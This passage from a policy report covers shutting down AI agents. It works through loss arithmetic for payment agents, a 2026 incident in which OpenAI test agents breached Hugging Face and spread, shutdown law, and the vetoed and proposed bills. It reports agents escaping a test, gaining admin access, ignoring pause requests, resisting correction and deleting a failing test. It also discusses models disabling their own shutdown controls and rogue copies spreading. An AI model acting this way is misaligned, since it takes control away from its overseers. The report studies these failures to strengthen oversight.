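with both sides measured from the moment the agents start to go wrong. Execution includes bringing their work to a safe state. Confirmation belongs in the sum because staff can repair an incomplete stop only if they discover it while there is still time.

If each of the 1,200 agents acts once every ten seconds, together they take 120 actions a second, or 216,000 in thirty minutes. They would take 4,200 even in the 35 seconds that OpenAI's Control Room may need to take effect.

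Most of those actions may be harmless. Suppose a faulty update makes one action in 1,000 a wrong payment, averaging $500, and the company can absorb a loss of $50,000. The agents reach that limit after 100 wrong payments, or 100,000 actions, which takes just under 14 minutes. If staff take five minutes to notice, 30 to decide, one to cut the agents off and ten to confirm that everything has stopped, the whole response takes 46 minutes. Even if the cut-off works the first time, it takes effect after 36 minutes, when the company has already lost about $130,000.

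The company can stop the agents faster, or it can change how they work to give itself more time. The table shows the effect of each change on its own. The last column assumes staff take thirty minutes to notice the problem instead of five.

| Change | Time until losses reach $50,000 | Is a 46-minute stop in time? | Is a 71-minute stop in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 minutes | No | No |
| Run 300 agents instead of 1,200 | 56 minutes | Yes | No |
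| Cap payments, so that the average wrong one is $100 | 69 minutes | Yes | No |
| Have the banks hold each payment for an hour, with a right to cancel | 74 minutes | Yes | Yes |
| Let each agent act only once a minute | 83 minutes | Yes | Yes |

Slowing the agents leaves the most time to stop them but loses five-sixths of their work. Holding payments for an extra hour is probably better, since suppliers will seldom mind the wait. The banks have to enforce the hold, because a limit in the agents' own code is no use if that code is faulty.

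The number of agents may also grow while staff are trying to stop them. If every agent, including the new ones, starts another every ten minutes, 1,200 agents become 9,600 in half an hour. They would add about 86 in the first minute, so staff who can stop 60 a minute would fall behind. Staff should first have the cloud company block new processes. At 60 a minute, they could then stop the original 1,200 in twenty minutes. Suspending the customer's whole account would be faster, but it would also halt any other work the customer runs there.

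### The Hugging Face incident

The incident described at the start of this report is the best-documented case of a company having to stop many agents at once. OpenAI's agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July 2026. About 1,200 agents were in contact with one another during the test, and Perez reports that 700 of them took part in the attack.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without knowing where it came from. It could do this because it controlled the servers and logins under attack. But a victim can protect only its own systems, and stopping the intrusion did not stop the agents at their source. OpenAI says that on 19 July agents gained administrator access to part of its own research infrastructure.

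OpenAI could stop the agents themselves, but it didn't yet know that they were responsible for the breach. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to find out whether OpenAI's data had been affected. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its own tests. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to revoke some logins that its investigators had found. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. This was four days after the disclosure and a week after the intrusion.

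Tracing the source matters because it shows who can act at the other layers. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and they also identified attribution as a key need.

Once OpenAI knew of the attack, it shut the systems down in stages. Within the first hours of 20 July, responders ended six workloads the agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 software repositories. The same day they blocked the test from running. By 23 July staff had reported that every workload using that family of models was shut down, and on 25 July the company halted all training and inference for the main model and its derivatives. On 29 July it shut down one more saved version of a model from the family, which staff had since found in light use. Some of these later steps were precautions,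 so they don't show that the attack lasted until 29 July. The last discovery does show that confirming a shutdown requires a complete inventory, because staff can't check that a system has stopped if they don't know it is running.

OpenAI also had earlier chances to stop the agents. One internal team noticed unauthorised internet access in late May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert and responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, but on-call staff advised them that they didn't need to stop it. After an outage on 4 July, the company took a compromised internal service offline and revoked the agents' credentials, but the leaders handling the outage did not understand the significance of the agents' contact with one another. The company resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging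 Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

A faster switch would not have helped on 27 June, because nobody decided to use one. On 7 July the problem was the decision to restart. Anyone who stops a system because of a fault needs to know that the fault is gone before restarting it, and the people who approve the restart need to hear from everyone who has seen the fault.

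Operators have little reason to rely on a stop order passed from one agent to another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that waited when another agent asked them to hold, but also one that complained that others had ignored its requests to pause. Operators should send the order to every agent separately, or cut off something that all the agents need.

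Security specialists disagree about how much the incident reveals about AI. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, of the cybersecurity company SentinelOne, blames negligence rather than an extremely capable AI, according to Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*. If he is right, the incident is weaker evidence about future systems, but the delays in detecting and tracing the agents still matter because an operator may need to stop agents quickly in either case.

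### OpenAI's thirty-minute rule

After the incident OpenAI adopted its rule that staff should pause a suspicious activity unless they can show within thirty minutes that the alert is false. Automated monitors now examine the models' written reasoning and their actions with software tools. According to OpenAI, the most severe alerts, such as those about a breach of a critical security boundary, page security and research staff at any hour, and those staff may end the experiment at once.

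The rule changes what happens when staff are unsure. In June, responders traced suspicious activity to a test and let the test continue. Under the new rule, if the alert had counted as severe, they would have had to show that it was mistaken before letting the test continue. They could not have shown this, because the alert was correct.

OpenAI is also building tools that can halt every test or agent of a certain type across the company. These would shorten the time needed to carry out a shutdown, which took days in July. It is also working on ending a test automatically if paged staff do not respond within a short time. Otherwise, agents could keep running indefinitely if the person alerted is asleep. OpenAI says its "end goal" is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems, with milder responses for less serious ones. It also promises clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can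 approve restarting it.

According to OpenAI, its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. Even if notification took the full thirty minutes and review took another thirty, staff would have had most of a day to stop the agents. But OpenAI made this estimate after studying the incident, and it used what it learned to improve the monitoring methods in its review. The estimate is therefore weaker evidence of how quickly staff would learn about an unfamiliar problem. Monitors also miss some harmful behaviour, so no response procedure can be the only safeguard.

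Thirty minutes may be reasonable for a research test in a closed environment. For the 1,200 payment agents, it is more than twice the 14 minutes the company has before it reaches its loss limit. A company that copies the rule should first work out its own time until serious harm, then give its staff whatever time is left after detection, execution and confirmation to decide. At the payment company, those three steps take 16 minutes, so with no other changes, no human decision could be fast enough.

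### False alarms and automatic stops

Removing the human decision would save a lot of time. Suppose a monitor detects the faulty payments after one minute and cuts the agents off 35 seconds later. By then they will have taken 11,400 actions and lost about $5,700, compared with $130,000 if staff spend thirty minutes deciding.

An automatic stop also acts on false alarms, and these may far outnumber real ones. Suppose the 1,200 agents work around the clock and complete 12,000 tasks a day, one of which goes seriously wrong. A monitor that wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the others raises 60 false alarms a day. If each alarm pauses one agent for half an hour, the company loses 30 of its 28,800 daily agent-hours, about 0.1 per cent. If each alarm pauses all 1,200 agents, the pauses add up to 30 hours a day and the company can hardly operate.

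It therefore makes sense to automate the narrow stops first. The system could pause a single agent on any alarm, and stop all the agents only if it flags four of them within the same minute. If false alarms were independent, four would occur that close together about once in 16 years. They are unlikely to be fully independent, because the agents run the same software and an update might set off hundreds of false alarms at once. The rule would then stop every agent unnecessarily, but the company could investigate before restarting them, and a good fallback would limit the disruption.

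A person may have information that the monitor lacks. The finance director might recognise an unusual burst of payments as the annual bonuses. She might also see that stopping halfway through a payroll would leave half the staff unpaid, and wait two minutes for the batch to finish. An automatic system can follow a rule about payrolls only if someone thought of it beforehand. An automatic stop may also leave nobody feeling responsible for it. An outsider who learns what triggers the system could shut the company down by imitating a faulty agent, a trick that a person might notice.

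But having a person present doesn't guarantee that they will make a decision. Perez describes how a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026, and his shirt tightened around his throat. For more than twenty minutes other passengers passed him without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. Perez also notes that stopping an escalator without cause can injure the people riding it.

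One compromise is to let the machine stop the agents and require a person to restart them. The company can then stop the agents quickly, and the person has time to consider the evidence before restarting them. The person can also restart them gradually. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in stages, after training a new filter against the weakness that had prompted the government's order. The payment company could restart ten agents, check their payments for a day and then restart the rest.

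If stopping a system can itself do serious harm within seconds, as with a hospital pump, the monitor should switch control to the fallback instead of stopping the system automatically.

### Copies outside the developer's control

None of these procedures can stop a copy of the model running on someone else's hardware. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of new technology, described to Gulf News a hypothetical case in which the people paying for the hardware might not know the system was there.

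#### Data centres and the grid

Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which researches AI risk, consider shutdown relatively straightforward technically if all the copies are in data centres. Someone still has to find out which data centres, and the researchers warn that tracking down a rogue system could be very difficult or effectively impossible. If copies have spread to personal computers, the researchers don't know whether shutdown is feasible at all. Their subjects for further research include shutting down parts of the electrical grid, weapons that disable electronics, and cyber weapons that reach very large numbers of machines.

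Even a data centre in a known location may be hard to stop from outside. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could cut the electricity to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control both quickly and lawfully. If the company didn't act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. The paper calls cutting power from the grid a weak backstop at best, partly because on-site backup power kept data centres running when they lost their grid connection in two recent events.

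Other customers would bear most of the cost. Suppose a data centre draws 50 megawatts in a district that uses 500, and the grid company can disconnect only the whole district. At the earlier figure of $10,000 per megawatt-hour, the other customers lose $4.5 million an hour. The data centre switches to its generators and may be the only customer still running. A separate supply line to the data centre would avoid most of these losses, but officials would still need someone on the site to shut off the generators.

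#### Measures with global reach

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considered a far more extreme case, in which a rogue AI has spread around the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. It excluded local measures such as cutting power to data centres, and examined three options that the United States might be able to carry out quickly and alone.

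The first is to shut down the internet, by interfering with the systems that direct its traffic or by physically disconnecting key equipment. This could slow the AI's spread and make it harder for copies to coordinate. Vermeer expects major technical and logistical barriers, and thinks a complete shutdown is unlikely because the internet has so many alternative routes. Even a partial shutdown would severely disrupt essential services. Each copy would also keep running on its own machine, as a single agent does when it is disconnected.

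Another option is to detonate nuclear weapons at high altitude, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong enough pulse would take about 150 detonations. Nobody knows how much equipment this would disable, because buildings shield their contents to varying degrees. Large computing facilities may be among the better protected. The pulse could wreck power grids that people need to survive and to keep fighting the AI. Other nuclear powers might mistake the detonations for an attack and retaliate. Vermeer regards the option as highly unattractive except in the most extreme circumstances.

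The last option is to release specialised AI programs to hunt the rogue one. This could do less collateral damage, but it remains speculative, and people might lose control of those programs too.

Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has spread worldwide. He recommends planning and coordinating before a crisis and, above all, preventing the situation from arising. His study is preliminary and based on a hypothetical system far more capable than the agents in the July incident, so it doesn't show that such a system is likely. It does give operators a strong reason not to count on these tools as a last resort.

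#### Keeping copies from spreading

Barnett and colleagues suggest several preparations that would cost much less than a blackout. Cloud companies, online banks and websites that offer paid work could check their customers' identities, making it harder for a rogue system to get computers and money. Stock markets, power grids and supply chains could have their own circuit breakers, so that a failure in one part doesn't bring down the rest. These circuit breakers would limit the harm even if nobody could find the AI. Chip licences would eventually stop any copy running on licensed hardware.

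For agents that might reach the model's weights, the time until serious harm may be the time it takes to copy them. A one-terabyte file takes about 13 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. If the data centre limits outgoing traffic from the machines involved to 100 megabits per second, the same file takes about 22 hours. Staff who need 71 minutes to stop the agents would be in time only with the limit in place.

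## Who may order a shutdown

Staff who have time to stop an agent may still hesitate if they don't know whether they are allowed to. Perez argues that the phrase "kill switch" draws attention to the device and away from the rules for using it. Someone has to decide in advance who may stop which parts of a system, what evidence is enough to justify a stop, and whose knowledge counts when people disagree. Someone also has to decide who reviews a stop afterwards and what must happen before the system runs again.

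The payment company could write its rules on one page. Any clerk may pause a single agent that seems to be paying the wrong people. The finance director or her deputy may stop all 1,200 agents, and may act on a clerk's report before an engineer has found the cause. Someone who did not give the order reviews it the next morning. The agents restart only after an engineer has shown that the fault is gone. Without these rules, a clerk who notices odd payments has to guess whether her manager will blame her for stopping legitimate ones.

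### Rules for older machines

People might not stop a machine even when everyone has the authority to do so. When Steven McCluskey was caught in the escalator near Boston, two of the passengers who passed him were willing to help and pulled at him briefly before moving on, but they didn't press the marked stop button beside them. The first call for help came after about twenty minutes. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding passengers to use the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped another rider in July 2026, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. One rescue doesn't prove that the campaign worked, but reminders are inexpensive.

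Washington's transit authority used to avoid advertising its escalator stop buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and injure riders. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled them. London instead deters pranksters by fining people who use an emergency system without reasonable cause.

Refineries limit who may order a shutdown because a sudden stop can be dangerous. US federal rules leave emergency shutdown to qualified operators, while an ordinary employee who sees a serious danger may only refuse to do the work. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, California began requiring refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the operator in charge of the unit order one. A hospital could divide authority over its AI systems in the same way, since the nurse who first sees a wrong dose may not know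 what else a shutdown would disrupt.

Aviation regulators also have rules for ending a stop. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, China grounded the model on 11 March 2019, Europe followed the next day, and the FAA did so on 13 March, before anyone had established the cause. The FAA set no date for the aircraft's return. When it lifted the ban in November 2020, it required specified corrections to each aircraft before it could fly. Regulators needed much less evidence to ground the aircraft than to let it fly again. The same approach suits an AI system that may be dangerous, provided people can manage without it while they investigate.

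### What stopped harmful AI systems

Perez's incident study drew on the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classified the incidents independently. Perez left out 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, and found no stop in about 80 per cent of the 1,213 he kept. He did not count withdrawing a product after the harm was complete as a stop.

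Institutions made most of the 241 stops. Companies decided to stop their own systems in 76 cases, officials ordered a stop in 58, courts did so in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut a system off in 34. A technical cut-off inside the system stopped it in the other 32. Perez found only two cases in which a system resisted being stopped. A driverless taxi pulled away from a police officer, and the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers after its operators first tried to correct it.

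The models also judged whether a stop had been possible in the 972 cases without one. They rated none as impossible. In 340 cases, somebody could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, either the legal authority to require a stop or the technology to carry one out was missing. The table divides these 632 cases by the kind of harm and then by how independently the system acted.

| Kind of harm or system | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share lacking authority |
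|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| System that is not an agent | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| System that assists a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agent | 5 | 30 | 14% |

COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend, is an example of missing authority. Critics documented its errors and racial bias, but no institution was responsible for suspending it, and the courts that heard challenges let it continue. A fatal 2016 crash is an example of missing technology. A Tesla on Autopilot failed to distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky and drove under it, killing the Tesla's driver.

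For agents, the figures suggest that a new legal power would often produce orders that nobody could carry out, but the agent row contains only 35 cases. Of the 30 that lacked technology, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and only six involved software agents, so the row provides little evidence about systems like the payment agents.

The classification is uncertain. The two models agreed on what had stopped a system in about 80 per cent of cases, but in only 60 per cent on whether a stop was feasible. They agreed even less on how independent a system was. Perez settled the disagreements with rules he had registered beforehand and judged some hard cases himself. When he re-examined 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed, he changed the classification of five, so two models can make the same mistake. The error rate is probably lower in easier cases.

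The claim that authority is usually what is missing depends on how one classifies deepfakes. Perez told the models to count deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as cases of missing authority, because victims mainly lacked a law requiring someone to remove the material. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 cases that lacked authority. If all 249 counted as missing technology instead, the share lacking authority would fall from 80 to 41 per cent.

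The finding that most systems kept running is firmer, because deciding the disputed cases the other way would raise their share from 80 to about 86 per cent. But a database of harms will miss many failures that somebody stopped quietly.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government had two models withdrawn without any law designed for the purpose. The Commerce Department issued an export control directive that applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees, which led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all users. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down. The government did not publish the directive or state its legal basis.

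The government's evidence was a demonstrated way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. No independent body had the job of deciding who was right. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts".

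The order also affected far more than its target. The concern was about what people could do with the models, but the order divided users by nationality, and Anthropic had no way to do that. If Fable 5's filters were reliable enough, an order to block only the requests they already diverted to a weaker model might have left the rest of the service running. Officials therefore need to know which controls a company has before they choose what to stop.

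The models' staged return was more orderly because the government first checked that Anthropic's new filter worked. This resembled the process for the 737 MAX, except that no law required the check. Under the same powers, the government could have kept the models offline without stating the conditions for their return.

### Laws in force and a vetoed bill

Perez surveyed forty instruments that govern AI, including laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping an AI system. None of them fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve during it or when the system may resume. No instrument in force covers the servers an AI system runs on, the chips inside them or the power supply.

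Some of the seven are not emergency powers. In California, a company that licenses out a generative AI system must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of discovering that the customer has removed the system's ability to mark its output as AI-generated, but the system can keep running for everyone else. Only three of the seven, from the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam, provide for stopping a system in operation. Under Vietnam's law, developers and providers must suspend or recall a system when a serious incident requires it, and state agencies can order them to do so.

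#### The European Union

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, providers of systems classed as high-risk must build them so that a human overseer can interrupt them with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings them to a safe state. The Act doesn't define a safe state or allow any public authority to press the button.

A separate article requires an organisation using such a system to suspend it if the organisation has reason to think it presents a risk, even when used as instructed. A hospital, for example, would have to judge this largely from the provider's own instructions. National authorities can require the provider to correct, withdraw or recall a dangerous system, but they may give it up to 15 working days to comply, which is far too long to stop an agent that is making fraudulent payments.

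A recital in the Act calls for built-in limits that the system cannot override, which is the closest the Act comes to shutdown that does not depend on the system's cooperation. Recitals introduce and explain the law but do not bind anyone by themselves. A provider could meet the literal terms of Article 14 with a button that sends the model a request to stop, although this would go against the recital.

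#### South Korea

Under a Korean law, the head of any central government agency may request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless there is good cause not to. Officials can therefore act without waiting for the company to decide that there is a danger.

But the science minister can only recommend that companies prepare for such a shutdown, so a company may receive a valid order and have no way to carry it out. The law also doesn't put one agency in charge, so several may act at once or each may wait for another. A newer Korean AI law, in force since January 2026, mentions emergency shutdown only to fund research into how it might work.

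#### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of a model, its training and any modified versions under their control. Some operators of large computing clusters would have needed a similar capability. Developers would also have had to state beforehand when they would shut a model down, and to consider whether doing so could disrupt critical infrastructure. The requirement would not have covered copies that other people had downloaded, because the developer would not have controlled them.

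### The AI Kill Switch Act

U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is a House bill, H.R. 9917, which Perez calls the first American proposal to give a public authority power over an AI system in operation. It covers a company that meets three conditions:

- It runs an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at market prices.
- It offers the system to others through a hosted service or a similar channel.
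- It earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

The bill exempts personal, academic and non-commercial use. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, would update the definitions every year.

Each covered company would have to be able to stop the model producing output, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The secretary would also have to consider the danger of disrupting critical infrastructure and whether to require other measures. These include milder steps for lesser risks, such as slowing the system or disabling one of its abilities, and moving the operations that depend on the system to a backup or an earlier version. The secretary would not have to require any of these measures, and the bill does not oblige a hospital or a utility to have a fallback ready.

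The secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that one of the following had occurred:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in damage;
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
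- a loss of control, which means that the system pursued a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

The order would have to be proportionate. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users where feasible, and confirm that it had carried out the order. Officials would then check for themselves that the model had stopped, for example by inspecting the site. This check is a strength because it provides evidence that doesn't depend on the company or the model.

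A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider the order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days of its issue. Perez points out that the order would have no time limit and no conditions for resuming operation.

The maximum penalty would be $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company earning $500 million a year from its system takes in about $1.4 million a day, and the larger fine would be about 15 times that. A company earning $20 billion a year would take in about $55 million a day and could pay the fine and keep the system running. The attorney general could also seek a court order, which would matter more to a company that large.

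The table compares the bill with the three laws above.

| Law or bill | Who could order a stop | What would justify it | Must the company be able to stop the system? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A human overseer | Not specified | Yes, for high-risk systems | Enacted |
| Korean emergency shutdown | The head of any central agency | Imminent harm to life or body | No, the minister may only recommend preparation | Enacted |
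| California SB 1047 | The developer | Conditions the developer sets beforehand | Yes | Vetoed in 2024 |
| H.R. 9917 | The Secretary of Homeland Security | One of four kinds of incident | Yes | Introduced in July 2026 |

#### Independence from the model

H.R. 9917 would require companies to have a way of stopping their systems, but would not require it to be independent of those systems. A company could meet the bill's wording with a control program that the model maintains, or one that shares an administrator's account with the model's agents. If the model then disabled the control, that would count as an incident and justify an emergency order, but the company might no longer be able to obey it. The secretary could require independence in the detailed rules, and CISA would have to publish voluntary standards for shutdown, but neither is certain to solve the problem.

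The bill also does not require companies to test the shutdown capability regularly. Under another clause, a violation caused by a technical defect does not count if the company fixes the defect within 30 days of discovering it. On its face, this would excuse a company that received an emergency order, found that its switch did not work and repaired it four weeks later. Requiring regular tests, with the results sent to CISA, would fill much of this gap.

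#### The cases that prompted the bill

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as an answer to both the Hugging Face attack and the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 episode. The emergency power probably would not have applied to either.

The attack took place during a test, and the bill's definition of an incident excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing". Anadolu Agency therefore described the attack as a warning that would not necessarily have activated the law. The government could argue that the exclusion no longer applied once the agents had escaped, since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. OpenAI could reply that it was still running a structured test, a term the bill doesn't define. The bill also requires that a model be offered to outsiders, and one of the models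 may not have met that condition because it was still in internal testing. Congress could remove most of the doubt by excluding only behaviour that stays inside the test environment and covering models that a company uses internally.

The government was worried that people would get around the safeguards on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Nobody had shown that the models had pursued a goal of their own, hidden anything or caused damage on the scale the bill requires. The revenue condition might also have excluded Fable 5, which came out in June 2026 and so earned nothing in 2025. If the $500 million has to come from that particular model, the bill could not have covered it before 2027. On that reading, the law would not cover a new model during its first months, when people know least about it, unless the secretary changed the definition.

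#### Openly released weights

The bill would do little about models whose weights anyone can download. A company that only publishes weights may not be covered, because it may not be offering the system through a hosted service or anything similar. A company that also runs the model for customers could be covered, but it could stop only the copies on its own servers. A cloud company that earned enough from running someone else's model could be covered too, which would extend the law to some large deployments. The secretary would have to consider how companies release weights when updating the definitions, but changing the definitions would not give a developer control over copies on other people's machines.

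#### Status

The bill's sponsors introduced it on 23 July 2026, according to the U.S. Congress record. When Perez reviewed it in early October, it was before a House subcommittee, and Lieu, a Democrat, had one co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

### Objections to a government power

Lieu and Moran mainly argue that no American law requires developers to keep a working way to intervene. Lieu's office also complains that the Commerce Department had to use an export law "awkwardly" in June. One supporter, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, expects such a requirement to help business, because customers will trust agents that developers can monitor and shut down.

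Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* presents the opposing case, mostly through Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. The article reports concerns that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident. That seems unfair, since the draft Lieu posted is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach. Thierer also doubts that the government could use such a law quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. He has a point, because the secretary would have to consult two other officials and establish that an incident had occurred. In July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible until OpenAI traced the attack. The duty to maintain a shutdown capability might still help, because the company could use that capability without waiting for an order.

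#### A false baseline of safety

Thierer warns that companies may do only what the law requires and stop competing on safety. The bill is open to this criticism because a company could comply with a switch that it had never tested and that its own model could disable. But competition has not yet produced firm public commitments either. Perez found that none of the safety policies published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI provided for halting a model already in operation. OpenAI's Control Room shows that a company may build such a mechanism anyway. A law that set a demanding minimum, including independence and regular tests, would be less likely to create a false sense of safety.

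Thierer also fears that American companies will fall behind Chinese ones, which American law does not govern. He compares AI with commercial drones, which he thinks American regulators have held back with years of approvals. The comparison is weak in one respect, because H.R. 9917 would not require anyone to approve a model before its release. A more likely harm is that foreign customers will avoid a service that an American official can switch off, though the June directive has already given them the same reason to do so.

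#### Unclear triggers

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) considers it "dangerously unclear" who would use AI kill switches, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. Under H.R. 9917, the secretary gives the order, but the grounds for it are vague. The bill's definition of lost control includes no minimum level of harm. A coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the fault is arguably pursuing a goal its operator did not intend, so it could meet the definition even though stopping it does not require a cabinet secretary.

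It is also unclear whether an agent that ignores a stop order has interfered with it. If ignoring an order counts as interference, even the low rates of non-compliance that Biyani and colleagues measured could produce many reportable incidents at a company with thousands of agents. Yet the secretary could not act on a well-founded warning of disaster until one of the listed incidents had happened. Korea's test of imminent harm to life or body is simpler and better suited to an emergency, although it would miss purely financial damage.

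#### Abuse of the power

Thierer worries most that officials might misuse the switch. He considers this especially dangerous for a technology people use to communicate, and raises the constitutional protection of free speech. *Reason* describes a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch", which its backers abandoned partly because it would have concentrated control in the government. An official could similarly shut down a model because of its political answers and claim that it was out of control.

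Rejecting H.R. 9917 would not remove the danger of abuse. In its June directive, the government used its existing export power to stop two models and did not publish its reasons. A statute could make abuse harder by defining the grounds for a shutdown and guaranteeing an appeal, but the bill would leave the export power in place alongside the new one. It would require a report to Congress but not a public explanation.

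Perez proposes tighter limits on emergency orders. Each order would identify the activity to stop, give reasons, limit disruption to other users and expire after a short period unless officials showed again that it was necessary. It would also state the conditions for restarting and who could certify that the company had met them. If an order expired after seven days, officials would have to justify an eighth, whereas under H.R. 9917 the company would have to persuade the secretary or a court to end the order. The disadvantage of Perez's proposal is that a dangerous system might restart because officials missed a deadline or could not yet prove their case.

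An outsider could also abuse the power to order a shutdown by impersonating an official. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator's privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. A company that receives an emergency order should therefore confirm it by calling a number it already has, on a line that its AI system does not run. Its staff can then carry out the order with controls outside the system.
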